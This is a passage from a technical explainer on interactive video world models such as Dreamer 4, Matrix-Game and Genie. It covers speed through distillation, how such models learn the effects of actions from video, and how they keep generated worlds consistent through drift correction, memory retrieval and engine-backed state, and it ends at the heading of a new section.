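Hafner and colleagues then gave up some of the speed they had gained to try to improve the videos. They added register tokens, extra vectors that correspond to no part of the picture and give the network working space. These did not improve the FVD, though the researchers thought the videos looked more consistent over time. Quadrupling the number of picture tokens from 64 to 256 reduced the speed by about a quarter and lowered the FVD from 91 to 57. The final model runs at 21.4 frames a second, just above Minecraft's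 20 but below Genie 3's 24, and at a quarter of Genie 3's resolution.

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because every model trained for 48 hours, which gave faster models more updates. A model that takes 9.8 seconds a step completes about 17,600 updates in 48 hours, while one that takes 1.5 seconds completes about 115,000. The improvement from 102 to 80 with alternating clip lengths may therefore be due to more training. So may the small gain from using past frames in fewer layers, which Hafner and colleagues tentatively attribute to the network focusing more on the current frame. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone with a fixed amount of training time, but it doesn't show which design would perform best if that time were unlimited.

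The FVD is computed on pieces of 16 frames, each lasting 0.8 seconds, so it can detect blur and strange colours late in a video, but not that a house has vanished since the player last looked. It also doesn't measure whether an action had the right effect. Lucid-v1, another Minecraft model, runs at 44 frames a second, twice as fast as Dreamer 4, but a human player couldn't complete any of the 16 test tasks inside it.

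### Distilling a slow video generator

Dreamer 4 learned to take large steps while it learned Minecraft. Other teams start from a finished video generator, which has already learned how a wide range of things look and move. They turn it into a fast frame-by-frame model by *distillation*, in which the slow generator is the teacher and the fast model is the student.

An influential early example is CausVid, a student model that Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from a teacher with attention in both directions in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*. The teacher took 50 steps and 219 seconds before it could show any of a 128-frame clip. Its full attention also requires computation that grows with the square of the clip's length (*Glance Forcing*, 2026). The student takes 4 steps, shows its first frames after 1.3 seconds, and then continues at about 9.4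 frames a second on one processor.

Yin and colleagues kept the teacher's architecture, so that the student could start with the teacher's weights, and added a restriction on attention. The student generates video in short chunks. Frames within a chunk can draw on each other in both directions, but never on a later chunk. In the first stage of training, the teacher generates examples, and the student learns to reproduce the path from each sample of noise to the finished video. The second stage, *distribution matching distillation*, no longer asks the student to copy particular videos. It adjusts the student $G_\phi$ along the gradient

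$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}\approx-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{data}}(\tilde x)-s_{\text{gen}}(\tilde x)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\phi}{\partial\phi}\right]$$

where $\tilde x$ is a video from the student with noise added. Each $s$ is a *score*, the direction in which a small change would make the video more probable. The teacher supplies $s_{\text{data}}$, the score under real video, while a second network, the critic, estimates $s_{\text{gen}}$, the score under the student's own output. The difference pushes the student towards videos that are common in reality but rare in its own output.

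Since only the two distributions have to match, the teacher can use later frames even though the student can't. Yin and colleagues found that such a teacher greatly reduced the build-up of errors, and the student could generate videos much longer than the 10-second clips it had trained on.

CausVid still had a mismatch between training and use. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) explains that the student generated each frame from earlier frames of real videos during training, but from its own earlier frames in use. A later method, Self Forcing, removes the mismatch by having the student generate whole videos during training, each frame from its own earlier frames, and applying the distribution-matching loss to the result. Storing every denoising step of every frame would take too much memory. According to *Solaris* (2026), a paper on a multiplayer Minecraft model, Self Forcing therefore picks a random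 noise level in each training round, stops denoising every frame at that level, and computes the clean frame implied by the network's prediction there. Over many rounds, the student is trained at all noise levels.

Most work in 2026 has kept this sequence and revised parts of it. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) first distils the generator into a fast model that still uses attention in both directions, then makes it causal, and applies Self Forcing last. *Causal Forcing* changes the stage in which the student copies the teacher's paths. If the teacher uses later frames, its first frame depends partly on noise in frames that the student cannot access. The same student input can then have several different targets, and the student learns a blurred average of them. *Causal Forcing* avoids this by first converting the teacher into a frame-by-frame model and taking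 the paths from that.

*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that colours still shift and pictures still blur in models trained on their own output, so the gap between training and use cannot be the only cause of drift. The paper notes that existing methods give the model only the end point of each earlier chunk's denoising and discard the steps that led there. *In-Context Forcing* (2026) instead suggests that a perfectly clean history lets too much detail leak into new frames, and uses histories with decreasing amounts of noise. Dreamer 4's slightly noisy history is a similar but simpler measure.

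*Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher and student the same architecture by letting the student keep bidirectional attention, whereas *Causal Forcing* makes the teacher causal. The student generates one segment of ten latent frames after another, with attention running in both directions within each segment. During training it generates up to six segments in a row, each continuing from the end of the previous one, and the loss applies to the last. The resulting model has 5 billion parameters and generates up to 40 frames a second at 720p.

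It needs nine processors for this, eight for the transformer and one for the decoder. Per processor, that comes to about 4.1 million pixels a second, against about 4.9 million for Dreamer 4, so the higher frame rate and resolution come mainly from more hardware. (The comparison is rough, since Matrix-Game's network is larger and simulates many kinds of scene.)

Wang and colleagues also found that once the transformer is fast, other parts of the system limit the speed. The original decoder took 0.76 seconds to decode a test clip of 17 frames. They trained a decoder with 75 per cent of its network pruned away, which took 0.13 seconds but lost some picture quality. The complete system ran at about 40 frames a second with the pruned decoder and about 26 with the original. Without storing part of the transformer's weights as 8-bit integers, it ran at 27. The largest gain came from using a fast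 approximate search on the graphics processor to find relevant past views, which is part of the model's long-range memory. Without that, the system ran at only 6.6 frames a second.

### Using the large network only once

Some world models generate each frame as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates words. In Microsoft's WHAM, a model of the combat game *Bleeding Edge*, each frame has 540 tokens, and each token needs its own pass through a large transformer. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) describes WHAM-RT, a faster version that divides the work between two networks. A large transformer processes the history once and produces a summary of it, along with a draft of all 540 tokens at the same time. A network half that size then masks 55 per cent of the draft, uses the summary to fill the gaps, and repeats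 this four times, masking a smaller share each time.

WHAM-RT generates 17.3 frames a second on one H100, about 79 times as many as WHAM. Without its five rounds of refinement it would generate 21.7, so the rounds add about 12 milliseconds per frame. They lower the FVD from 148 to 115. When Stevenson and colleagues gave the small network no summary of the past, the FVD rose to 2,576.

WHAM-RT is faster than WHAM, but its video quality is lower. Six expert annotators compared 180 pairs of 11-second clips without knowing which model had made which. They preferred WHAM in 44 per cent of cases and WHAM-RT in 20 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. The gap was wider in longer videos. After 900 frames, the FVD was 489 for WHAM-RT and 244 for WHAM.

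All these speeds depend on data-centre hardware. *Light Forcing* (2026) notes that even models with only about four denoising steps struggle to run in real time on weaker devices.

### Latency and throughput

*Latency* is the delay between an action and the first frame that shows its effect. *Throughput* is the number of frames a system produces per second across all the rollouts it is running. CausVid cut the wait for the first frame from 219 seconds to 1.3, a factor of about 170, but raised throughput only from 0.6 frames per second to 9.4, a factor of about 16.

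A human player needs low latency, and a high frame rate does not guarantee it. Matrix-Game 3.0 generates ten latent frames at once as a segment, so a key press that arrives after a segment has begun must wait for the next one. At 40 frames a second, a segment lasts at least a quarter of a second, and probably longer, because each latent frame in such models usually covers several video frames. Using a separate processor for decoding raises throughput, because it can decode one segment while the others generate the next, but each frame must still be generated and decoded before the player sees it. Dreamer 4 generates one frame at a time, so it can respond to a new action in the next frame.

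For agent training, throughput matters much more than latency. A delay between frames doesn't affect the policy, because the simulated world doesn't advance until the next frame is generated. The frames of one rollout must be generated in order, but separate rollouts can run in parallel. A processor usually produces more frames in total that way, because it loads the network's weights once for the whole batch.

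Agents can often skip the decoder too. Dreamer 4's policy works from the transformer's internal features, and Hafner and colleagues decoded imagined rollouts only so that people could look at them. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) also treats decoding as optional in its model.

An agent may not need the sharpest picture either. In one test by Li and colleagues, a world model had to pick the best of 50 possible movements for a robot arm placing a mug on a plate. A version of the video generator Wan picked a successful movement in 28 per cent of 50 scenes with one pass for each latent, 22 per cent with two and 20 per cent with four. The extra passes brought no visible benefit, though the decline may be chance, given so few scenes and a single training run.

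Even so, long tasks require a lot of computation. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond in Minecraft. At 21 frames a second, Dreamer 4 takes about 19 minutes to generate that many frames, so one imagined attempt lasts nearly as long as a real one. One H100 would need 13 days to generate a thousand attempts in succession. A thousand H100s could generate them in 19 minutes, but would use the same total processor time unless each ran several attempts at once. Dreamer 4 avoids most of this computation by imagining only part of a game in each rollout. The rollout starts from a recorded moment, and an estimate of future reward replaces everything after it ends.

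## How the model learns what actions do

A recording of a platform game may show a character rising into the air, but not whether the player pressed the jump button or a spring launched the character. Most video on the internet also lacks a record of the actions behind what it shows. A network can learn from such video what usually happens next, but an interactive world model also has to predict what would happen if the player pressed something else, so it has to connect changes on the screen with particular controls.

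### Actions inferred from video alone

Genie 1 learned without any recorded controls. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate network, the *latent action model*, to find a small set of codes that account for the differences between consecutive frames. Its encoder $e$ receives the frames so far and the next frame, and produces a code $k_t$. Its decoder $g$ then has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes alone:

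$$k_t=e(o_{\le t},o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=g(o_{\le t},k_{\le t})$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat o_{t+1}$ and the real frame. The decoder already has the past, so the code helps only with what the past doesn't determine, such as whether the character is about to jump. There are only eight possible codes, so each can carry at most three bits of information. Without this limit, the encoder could pass a compressed copy of the whole next frame through the code, and the decoder could reconstruct the frame without learning anything about actions.

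Bruce and colleagues then trained the dynamics model, which generates the game, to predict each frame from earlier frames and these codes. During play there is no next frame to encode, so they discarded the encoder and decoder and kept only the eight codes. The player picks a code at each step, and the dynamics model generates the next frame.

The codes have no names, so a person has to try each one to find out what it does. An agent meant to play a real game needs a mapping from codes to buttons. A researcher can build one from a short recording in which the buttons are known, by having the encoder assign a code to each frame and counting how often each button occurs with each code. In CoinRun, a simple platform game for research, Bruce and colleagues needed only 200 labelled examples for a policy trained on codes to match one trained on the real actions.

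The encoder cannot separate what the player caused from everything else that changed. With so few codes, training favours the unpredictable changes that affect the most pixels. A moving camera changes nearly every pixel, far more than a small character's jump does. In many platform games the camera follows the character, so the code for "run right" may partly represent the scenery scrolling left. This confusion shows only when the character runs but the camera stays still, for example at the end of a level. In hand-held footage, most of the codes could end up representing the movements of the person filming.

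The codes also describe the effects of actions rather than the commands themselves. When a player presses "right" against a wall, nothing on the screen changes, so the encoder cannot distinguish this from pressing nothing.

### Recorded controls, and video without them

The Minecraft dataset used to train Dreamer 4 contains 2,541 hours of video with the mouse and keyboard input for every frame. OpenAI collected it from paid players for its own Minecraft agent, VPT. Hafner and colleagues represent the keyboard as 23 keys, each pressed or not, and the mouse movement as one of 121 classes. That gives about a billion combinations per frame, compared with Genie 1's eight codes, though players use only a tiny fraction of them.

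Recordings like these are expensive. To get by with fewer, OpenAI used them to train a second network that infers the actions in a video, and then used its predictions to label 270,000 hours of Minecraft play from YouTube. But such a network can recognize only the controls of the game it was trained on, and its mistakes become false labels.

Dreamer 4 can instead leave missing actions blank. The network turns each part of an action into vectors and adds them to one further vector, which it also learns. If a video has no recorded actions, the network receives only this extra vector. Leaving out past actions for simplicity, such a video teaches the model a mixture:

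$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t})=\sum_a p(a\mid o_{\le t})\;p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a)$$

The first factor in the sum is how often players take action $a$ in that situation, and the second is what follows from it. Suppose many unlabelled clips show players at a door, where some open it and others turn away. The model can learn from these clips that both happen and what each looks like. It then needs labelled clips only to learn which button goes with which outcome, so a small number might be enough.

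### How many labelled hours Minecraft needed

Hafner and colleagues tested this by training five models, each on all 2,541 hours of video. One model received no actions, three received the actions for the first 10, 100 or 1,000 hours, and one received all of them. Each model then received 320 frames from recordings it had not trained on and used the player's recorded actions to generate the next 16. The researchers compared these with the real frames on two measures.

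The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) compares the images pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where $M$ is the largest value a pixel can have and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. The unit is the decibel, and halving the squared error adds about 3 decibels.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares small patches $x$ and $y$ from the same place in the two images and averages the results:

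$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, which reflects contrast, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two patches, which is high when their light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by a number close to zero. Identical patches score 1.

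Hafner and colleagues measured PSNR and SSIM on a scale where the model trained without actions scored 0 per cent and the model trained with all of them scored 100 per cent. With 10 hours of actions, or 0.4 per cent of the recordings, the model scored 53 per cent on PSNR and 75 per cent on SSIM. With 100 hours, it scored 85 per cent on PSNR and 100 per cent on SSIM. The labelled hours came from the start of the dataset and covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have, so a random 10 hours might have produced better results.

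These percentages are shares of a gain, so they don't show how large the gain was. Collecting 100 hours of labelled data, or 7.2 million frames at 20 frames a second, is easy in a game but slow on a robot. The test also covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. That is long enough to show whether the view turns when the mouse moves, but the test provides little evidence about actions whose effects come later, such as crafting a tool that the player takes out a minute afterwards.

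### Controls in places without labels

A second experiment tested whether the model could apply what it had learned about the controls to places where it had no action labels. Minecraft has three separate worlds, called dimensions. Most play happens in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three but supplied actions only for the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, it achieved 76 per cent of the gain in PSNR and 80 per cent of the gain in SSIM of a model trained with all the actions.

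The unlabelled video was essential to this. In an earlier trial, a model trained only on the Overworld generated poor continuations from Nether scenes. The model trained with unlabelled video seems to have learned from that video what the Nether looks like, learned from the Overworld what the controls do, and combined the two.

Hafner and colleagues see this as a step towards learning simulators from general web video. The result supports the idea, but the Nether differs from the Overworld much less than web video differs from Minecraft. All three Minecraft dimensions share the same first-person camera, body and keys, and "forward" moves the player in the same way in each. Web video has cuts, zooms, several people in one shot and many activities, such as kneading dough, for which nobody has defined a set of buttons.

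Even within Minecraft, an average score over all actions can hide failures. A player can safely sleep in a bed in the Overworld, but the bed explodes if the player tries to use it in the Nether or the End. If a model predicted the Overworld result in all three places, its average score would hardly change, because players rarely try to use beds in the other two.

### When the model ignores the controls

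*Astra* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to general video. It adds action inputs to an already trained text-to-video generator. Its training data include driving, exploration on foot and robot arms, with recorded or estimated movements for each. So the generator's original training supplies the appearance, but each kind of control still needs its own labels.

A model may also fail to use the labels it is given. Zhu and colleagues found that a longer history made the generated video more consistent but weakened its response to actions, an effect they call *visual inertia*. Most real footage moves smoothly, so a model can predict the next frames fairly well from the past frames alone. If a car has been driving straight for ten seconds, the model can keep its training error low by continuing straight and giving little weight to the steering input. The error becomes large only when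 the driver turns, which is rare.

One of their remedies is to add noise to the past frames during training, so that the model cannot simply copy them and has to rely more on the action. Another remedy works during generation. Zhu and colleagues randomly leave out the actions in training, so the network can predict a denoising direction $v$ both with the action $a$ and without it, written $\varnothing$. They then exaggerate the difference:

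$$v_{\text{guided}}=v(\varnothing)+s\,\big(v(a)-v(\varnothing)\big)$$

Setting $s=1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger $s$ strengthens the action's effect. The method can help a model that responds too weakly to actions, but it can only amplify effects the model has already learned.

Astra also has to handle controls of different forms. Camera movements and robot poses are both sets of continuous numbers, but with different meanings, while a key press is a choice from a list. The model first converts each control into a vector of the same size. A small network, the router, then selects a few of the model's specialised networks, or experts, to process the vector, and the model sums their outputs, weighted by the router. This lets a single model accept a steering command in one scene and a gripper movement in another.

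### Actions from a game engine

Researchers can also produce the labels and the video together. *Building Pretraining Data for World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. A program sends key presses to a virtual character, so the correct label for each frame is known before the engine renders it.

The system works in two stages because the engine's high-quality renderer cannot easily run alongside its real-time physics. In the first stage, the character walks through a scene while the engine computes gravity, slopes and collisions, and the system records the key presses and the positions of the character and cameras for every frame. In the second stage, a new process restores the recorded positions frame by frame and renders the video. This stage doesn't recompute the motion, so the recorded key presses and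 positions still match the video.

Five cameras film each one-minute run at once, from above, from behind, from both sides and through the character's eyes. This addresses the confusion in Genie 1's codes because the same key press produces five different changes on the screen, and the data record the camera's movement separately from the character's.

Wang and colleagues bought 2,384 packs of ready-made scenery and kept 429 scenes after checking for crashes, invisible obstacles and poor image quality. Using 40 characters and 200 graphics processors, they produced 2,691 hours of video at 1080p and 6,076 hours at 720p, together more than three times as long as the Minecraft recordings.

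The range of actions is much narrower, though. The data contain only nine: moving in four directions, moving along four diagonals, and standing still. Walking forward and standing still make up a little over half of the data. A model can learn from this how a view changes as somebody walks, but not how to open a drawer, because none of the characters opens one. It also learns the engine's version of physics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bought scenery has its own biases, and that nobody yet knows whether their filters for attractive images select the most useful training video.

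For these reasons, developers tend to mix sources. According to Wang and colleagues, Matrix-Game 3.0 combines Unreal scenes, automatically collected gameplay from commercial games, and real-world video. DreamX-World, another interactive model, uses a similar mixture and computes the camera's path from the real footage.

### Text as a control

Text prompts let users request events that have no assigned button, as with Genie 3's promptable events and Genie 4's live edits. Captions for ordinary video are also much easier to obtain than records of key presses, so text may be the easiest way to control a wide range of events.

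But a typed event changes the world without the agent having to act. If a user types "the door opens", the door opens, and an agent standing in front of it learns nothing about using handles. A robot that had learned to open doors by issuing this sentence would not know how to open a real one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter see the value of events for agents in "what if" scenarios, where the agent has to cope with something unexpected. Text works well for this because the agent isn't supposed to cause the event.

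In Genie 3, the agent's own controls were limited to camera movements and the "interact" button that Hafner and colleagues mention. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested the model with SIMA, DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds, which pursued a given goal by sending navigation actions. Dreamer 4 has learned Minecraft's full mouse and keyboard input, so a player can choose an item, aim at a particular block, place the item there and arrange ingredients on a crafting table. However, these controls apply only to Minecraft.

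Data may explain part of this difference. Software can estimate camera movement from ordinary video, and Wang and colleagues report that the camera labels for SANA-WM, a world model, were obtained from public footage this way. No comparable method can recover a full set of hand movements or button presses from an arbitrary clip. Moving and looking around also mean much the same in every scene, whereas pressing a single "interact" button could mean picking up a cup or pushing it over. DeepMind has not disclosed how Genie 3 learned its controls, so this explanation is a guess.

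Google DeepMind says the people in its Genie 4 sample recordings used a keyboard and mouse to navigate and move the camera, and text to steer the scene. It suggests that agents such as SIMA could learn new skills in these worlds, but lists this as a future application and does not specify which actions an agent could send. The direct controls it documents are therefore still movement and camera.

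DeepMind's one robotics example for Genie 4 also relies on text. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. In the SIMA test, Genie 3 had no access to the agent's goal, so SIMA could reach it only through its own actions. The robotics captions describe what is supposed to happen, so the simulated robot may complete a step because the caption mentions it, whether or not any real sequence of motor commands would have worked. DeepMind's example doesn't mention the motor commands that a robot's policy would have to produce.

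## How a generated world stays consistent over time

An interactive world model can respond correctly to every key press and still generate a world that becomes inconsistent over time, through drift or forgetting. In *drift*, small errors in one frame feed into later frames, and the picture gradually departs from the original world. In *forgetting*, a place or object drops out of the context, the stretch of past frames available to the model, and the model generates a replacement when the player returns to it.

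Oasis had trouble with both forgetting and drift. It forgot landscapes when a player looked away, as AI Weirdness' *Minecraft with object impermanence* also describes. When Decart let players start from their own image, the worlds drifted and soon no longer resembled it, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated game Oasis now turns images into playable 3D worlds* (2024). Decart's own list of things to improve included hazy pictures and poor recall of earlier frames.

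Hafner and colleagues give the context length of Oasis as 1.6 seconds, or 32 frames at 20 frames a second. If the player looks at the sky for two seconds, even a perfect predictor with that context would have to pick one of the many landscapes that could lie below. Forgetting can therefore happen without any mistake by the model, whereas drift requires mistakes but can happen while the player stands still and nothing leaves the screen.

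### How errors build up

A simple formula shows why one model can drift much faster than another. Suppose each new frame adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ and also inherits the previous frame's error multiplied by a factor $L$. Starting from a perfect picture, the error after $T$ frames is

$$e_T=\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1})$$

The error levels off at $100\,\varepsilon$ when $L=0.99$, but when $L=1.01$ it passes two million $\varepsilon$ after 1,000 frames, or 50 seconds of Minecraft. The formula only holds while errors are small, and a real picture would be unrecognizable long before the error grew that large. So over a long session, shrinking the errors from earlier frames matters more than keeping new errors very small.

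Training a model to predict the clean next frame from damaged past frames helps it handle errors in earlier frames. Dreamer 4 is trained this way, using noisy histories.

Random noise is only a rough imitation of a model's own mistakes, which can have patterns such as a slow shift in colour. Matrix-Game 3.0 therefore trains on its own errors. Each time the model predicts a clean latent $\hat x$ during training, Wang and colleagues store its difference from the true latent $x$. They later draw a stored difference at random and add it to the history of a training example:

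$$\delta=\hat x-x,\qquad \tilde x=x+\gamma\,\delta$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the damage. Their sample videos show no obvious drift, but they publish no measurement of how much this step contributes.

Such training teaches a model to return to a plausible picture, which may differ from the original one. If an error removes one of a house's four windows, the result still looks like a house. Once the earlier frames have left the context, the model has no information showing that a window is missing.

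Correcting drift does not prevent forgetting. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 can generate high-quality images indefinitely, but that its scenes stay consistent only within its 9.6-second context.

### What a longer context costs

The obvious answer to forgetting is a longer context. But a transformer's key-value cache grows with each frame, in every layer that attends to the past:

$$\text{stored numbers}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{tokens per frame}\times\text{numbers per token}\times\text{frames}$$

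The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

The video model in *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 30 layers. Each of its latents covers four video frames and has 405 tokens, and each token has a key and a value of 3,072 numbers each in every layer. One latent therefore adds about 75 million numbers to memory, or 149 megabytes if each number takes two bytes. At 60 frames a second, keeping every latent would take 2.2 gigabytes for each second of play and 134 gigabytes for a minute, about seven times the whole system's peak memory use. The model instead keeps the last 20 latents, which cover 1.3 seconds, and a few older frames.

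Dreamer 4 reduces computation by letting only every fourth layer attend to the past, and its context of 192 frames is six times as long as that of Oasis. At 20 frames a second, this context covers 9.6 seconds, or 0.8 per cent of the 20 minutes that a practised player needs to find a diamond. If the player sets down a crafting table and walks away for ten seconds, the context no longer contains any frame that shows the table.

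Training would also take more compute. Hafner and colleagues train on clips of 256 frames, longer than the context, because a model whose context always began at the start of a clip would come to depend on that and fail in longer sessions. A 20-minute context would therefore need training clips of more than 20 minutes. They name short memory as one of the main reasons Dreamer 4 is far from a full copy of Minecraft.

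### Memory beyond the recent frames

A model can avoid much of this cost by consulting only the old frames that matter now. Matrix-Game 3.0 selects them by camera position. For each view it is about to generate, the system compares the region of space in front of the camera with the region that each earlier frame covered, and scores the overlap:

$$s(i,j)=\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(F_i\cap F_j)}{\mathrm{Vol}(F_i)}$$

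Here $F_i$ is the region in the new view and $F_j$ is the region in the old frame. If the old camera covered 70 per cent of $F_i$, the score is 0.7. The fast version estimates the score by placing sample points in $F_i$ and counting how many the old camera covered.

In training, the transformer receives five retrieved latents, four latents of recent history and ten noisy latents to complete. It also receives the relative camera positions and each frame's original number, so it can tell whether a view is from a second ago or a minute ago. Wang and colleagues had looked at other designs first. Selecting old material by its similarity to the new frame was unreliable, because the new frame is mostly noise at the start of denoising. Feeding retrieved frames through a separate branch of the network made training slow.

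Wang and colleagues tested the memory by having the camera retrace its path, so that the second half of a video should show the places from the first half again. Façades and fine textures reappear in the published examples, but these are selected videos without scores, so the failure rate is unknown. A retraced path through a quiet scene is also an easy case, since nothing should have changed.

The overlap score depends only on geometry and doesn't account for walls, so a frame from the next room can score highly even though a wall hid the place from that camera. The score also has no term for time. If a player looks at a tree, cuts it down and walks away, the frames with the tree and the frames with the stump come from nearly the same camera position, and the system may retrieve either. The search also takes longer as old frames accumulate.

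Another method keeps the whole recent past but stores older parts of it in less detail. *Programmable World Model* divides the history into recent, middle and distant frames and gives each group fewer tokens per frame than the one before. Suppose a frame normally takes 256 tokens. If the last 16 frames keep all of them, the 64 before those keep 64 each, and the 256 before those keep 16 each, then 12,288 tokens cover 336 frames, compared with only 48 at full detail. Small details are lost first. A distant frame may still show that there was a village by the river, but not how many torches stood at its gate. The history also has a fixed maximum length, so the model eventually drops the frames that show the village. Only the opening frame stays permanently, as an anchor for the scene's general appearance.

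A 3D map can keep places for longer. *Programmable World Model* adopts one from an earlier system, AlayaWorld. Software estimates how far away the surface at each pixel is, and uses this to place the pixel in space:

$$X=c+R\,\big(d\,K^{-1}(u,v,1)^{\top}\big)$$

where $(u,v)$ is the pixel's position in the image, $d$ the estimated depth, $K$ a description of the lens, and $R$ and $c$ the camera's orientation and position. Before the model generates new frames, the software projects the relevant stored pixels into the new camera view. The result is a rough picture of what should be there, with gaps where no camera has looked. The video model receives it as a guide and fills in the rest.

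The map gives exact positions only if the depth and camera estimates are right. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in estimated camera positions can add up until the scene collapses. The map also stores generated frames, so it includes any mistakes in them. It suits buildings much better than moving things, because the pixels of a dog that ran past, for example, would stay where the camera last captured it.

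Retrieval, compression and mapping preserve what the camera saw, but none of them simulates what has happened since. If a monster is chasing the player and the player looks away for five seconds, the stored frames show only the monster's old position. Likewise, a candle should burn down and a cart on a slope should roll to the bottom while out of view. The video model may generate a guess at such changes, but its memory does not inform that guess.

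### A program for the state, a video model for the picture

Several systems from 2026 hand this job to a conventional program. In *Programmable World Model*, a lightweight engine stores every character and object as a box in 3D space, with a position, size and orientation, and with further entries such as health or allegiance. One step of the game has three parts:

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=P(s_{t+1},C_{t+1}),\qquad o_{t+1}=G(M_{t+1},\dots)$$

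The engine $F$ applies the player's action and the rules to the state $s_t$. A fixed procedure $P$ projects the boxes into the view of the camera $C_{t+1}$ and marks each with its identity, category and direction of movement. The video model $G$ then generates an image over these marked areas, using the compressed history and the 3D map. The engine moves the boxes whether or not they are in view, so a monster behind the player continues to approach.

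To set up a world, detection software finds the objects in an opening image, and a language model writes the rules from the user's description. The paper uses boxes as a compromise between text and full 3D models. A text description doesn't specify where anything stands, while a full 3D model with joints would specify everything but require the program to work out how each limb moves when a character falls. With boxes, the engine records that the character has fallen and where, and the video model generates the movement of the limbs.

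In a test with 50 short combat scenes, a separate AI judge counted the living characters in 400 generated frames, and its count matched the engine's record in 94 per cent of them. For two ordinary interactive world models, LingBot-World-V2 and YUME, the figures were 41 and 32 per cent. The judge also found a dead character on screen after 98 per cent of the deaths the engine had recorded, compared with 8 per cent for LingBot-World-V2 and 58 per cent for YUME.

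The comparison somewhat favors the hybrid, which received a map of where every character stood, while the two rival models received only a change in their text prompt when a character died. The hybrid's team also built the benchmark. The test shows that the video model mostly follows the engine, as the design requires, but it is weaker evidence of how well the rivals would keep track of events they had generated themselves. In 24 of the 400 frames, the number of people alive in the picture still differed from the number in the engine.

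Matrix-Game 4.0 gives the video model a fuller sketch. Its engine renders a crude version of each frame, with boxes for buildings, a cylinder and a sphere for a tree, and a checkerboard for the ground, and the video model turns this into a detailed picture. A template also converts the engine's records into a caption that lists the visible objects and what they are doing. When a player shoots at an oil barrel, the engine computes whether the shot hits and the barrel explodes, and the video model draws the explosion. On a single high-end gaming graphics card, the system generates 60 frames a second at 480p, and a key press takes 112 milliseconds to show on the screen.

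The sketch also limits drift. In a purely generated world, each frame depends on earlier generated frames, whereas here the engine supplies the correct layout for every frame. Appearance can still drift or disappear, because the engine stores a box for a cottage and no record of how the video model painted it. To keep the cottage's door dark red, the model needs either a caption that mentions the color or an old frame that shows it. For this reason, Matrix-Game 4.0 still gives its video model reference frames and three frames from its spatial memory.

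### Gemini's part in Genie 4

Google DeepMind does not describe such an engine for Genie 4. The model's continuity depends partly on the Gemini models that interpret prompts, plan events and, according to Mynavi News, check whether each step has succeeded.

Such supervision could help preserve the effects of events that are no longer in the visual memory. A written note that the vase is broken takes up almost no space, and the system could pass it to the world model an hour later as easily as a second later, but the note would not record where each piece fell. DeepMind hasn't disclosed whether Gemini keeps such notes, how often it compares them with the picture, or what it does when the two conflict. The company acknowledges that objects can still drift.

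One sample prompt on DeepMind's page includes "Exactly two axolotls, no more." In Matrix-Game 4.0, the engine would store the number of animals and keep it at two until a rule changed it. In Genie 4, as far as DeepMind has described it, the prompt guides the models toward two animals in each new frame but doesn't guarantee that number. *Programmable World Model* similarly points out that a prompt can make a door open but doesn't create a rule for when doors open later.

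### Explicit and learned state

An explicit state is reliable because ordinary code maintains it. A developer can read each character's health, change it, save the game and run the same moment again. Several players can share one world because each player's view comes from the same state. If a rule is wrong, a developer can find the line of code and correct it.

The main objection is that someone has to specify everything in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a player who asks for monsters to swarm in from all directions. Someone must then define where the monsters appear, how they move and attack, and what counts as winning. Zhang and colleagues expect language models that write code to do most of this work, and even to add content during play. If a player opens a door with nothing behind it, the language model can create a storage room with a locked chest and register both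 with the engine, which tracks them from then on. This makes the rules easier to write but doesn't make them accurate, and an engine will apply even a wrong rule about friction consistently.

The hybrids are also narrow so far. Zhang and colleagues train a separate video model for each game, on 1,712 hours of paired sketches and finished pictures from four scenes in Unreal Engine. A purely learned model needs no list of objects and no rules. It can generate smoke, splashing water or a crowd because it has learned from video of them, but nothing guarantees that the crowd will contain the same people when the camera returns.

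*Programmable World Model* describes two designs that fall in between. In StatePlay, the network predicts game variables such as health alongside the picture. In MASS, several players share a recorded state that a learned model updates. People can inspect the state in both designs, but a wrong prediction becomes part of the record and affects everything after it.

The choice depends on what an agent is supposed to learn. In a hybrid, the agent sees realistic pictures, but the engine's rules determine most of the consequences of its actions. That suits tasks whose important facts are easy to list, such as who is alive, which doors are locked and how much ammunition is left. A robot learning to fold a towel needs to track the shape of the cloth, which neither the boxes of *Programmable World Model* nor the crude sketches of Matrix-Game 4.0 record.

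## How a policy is trained inside the model

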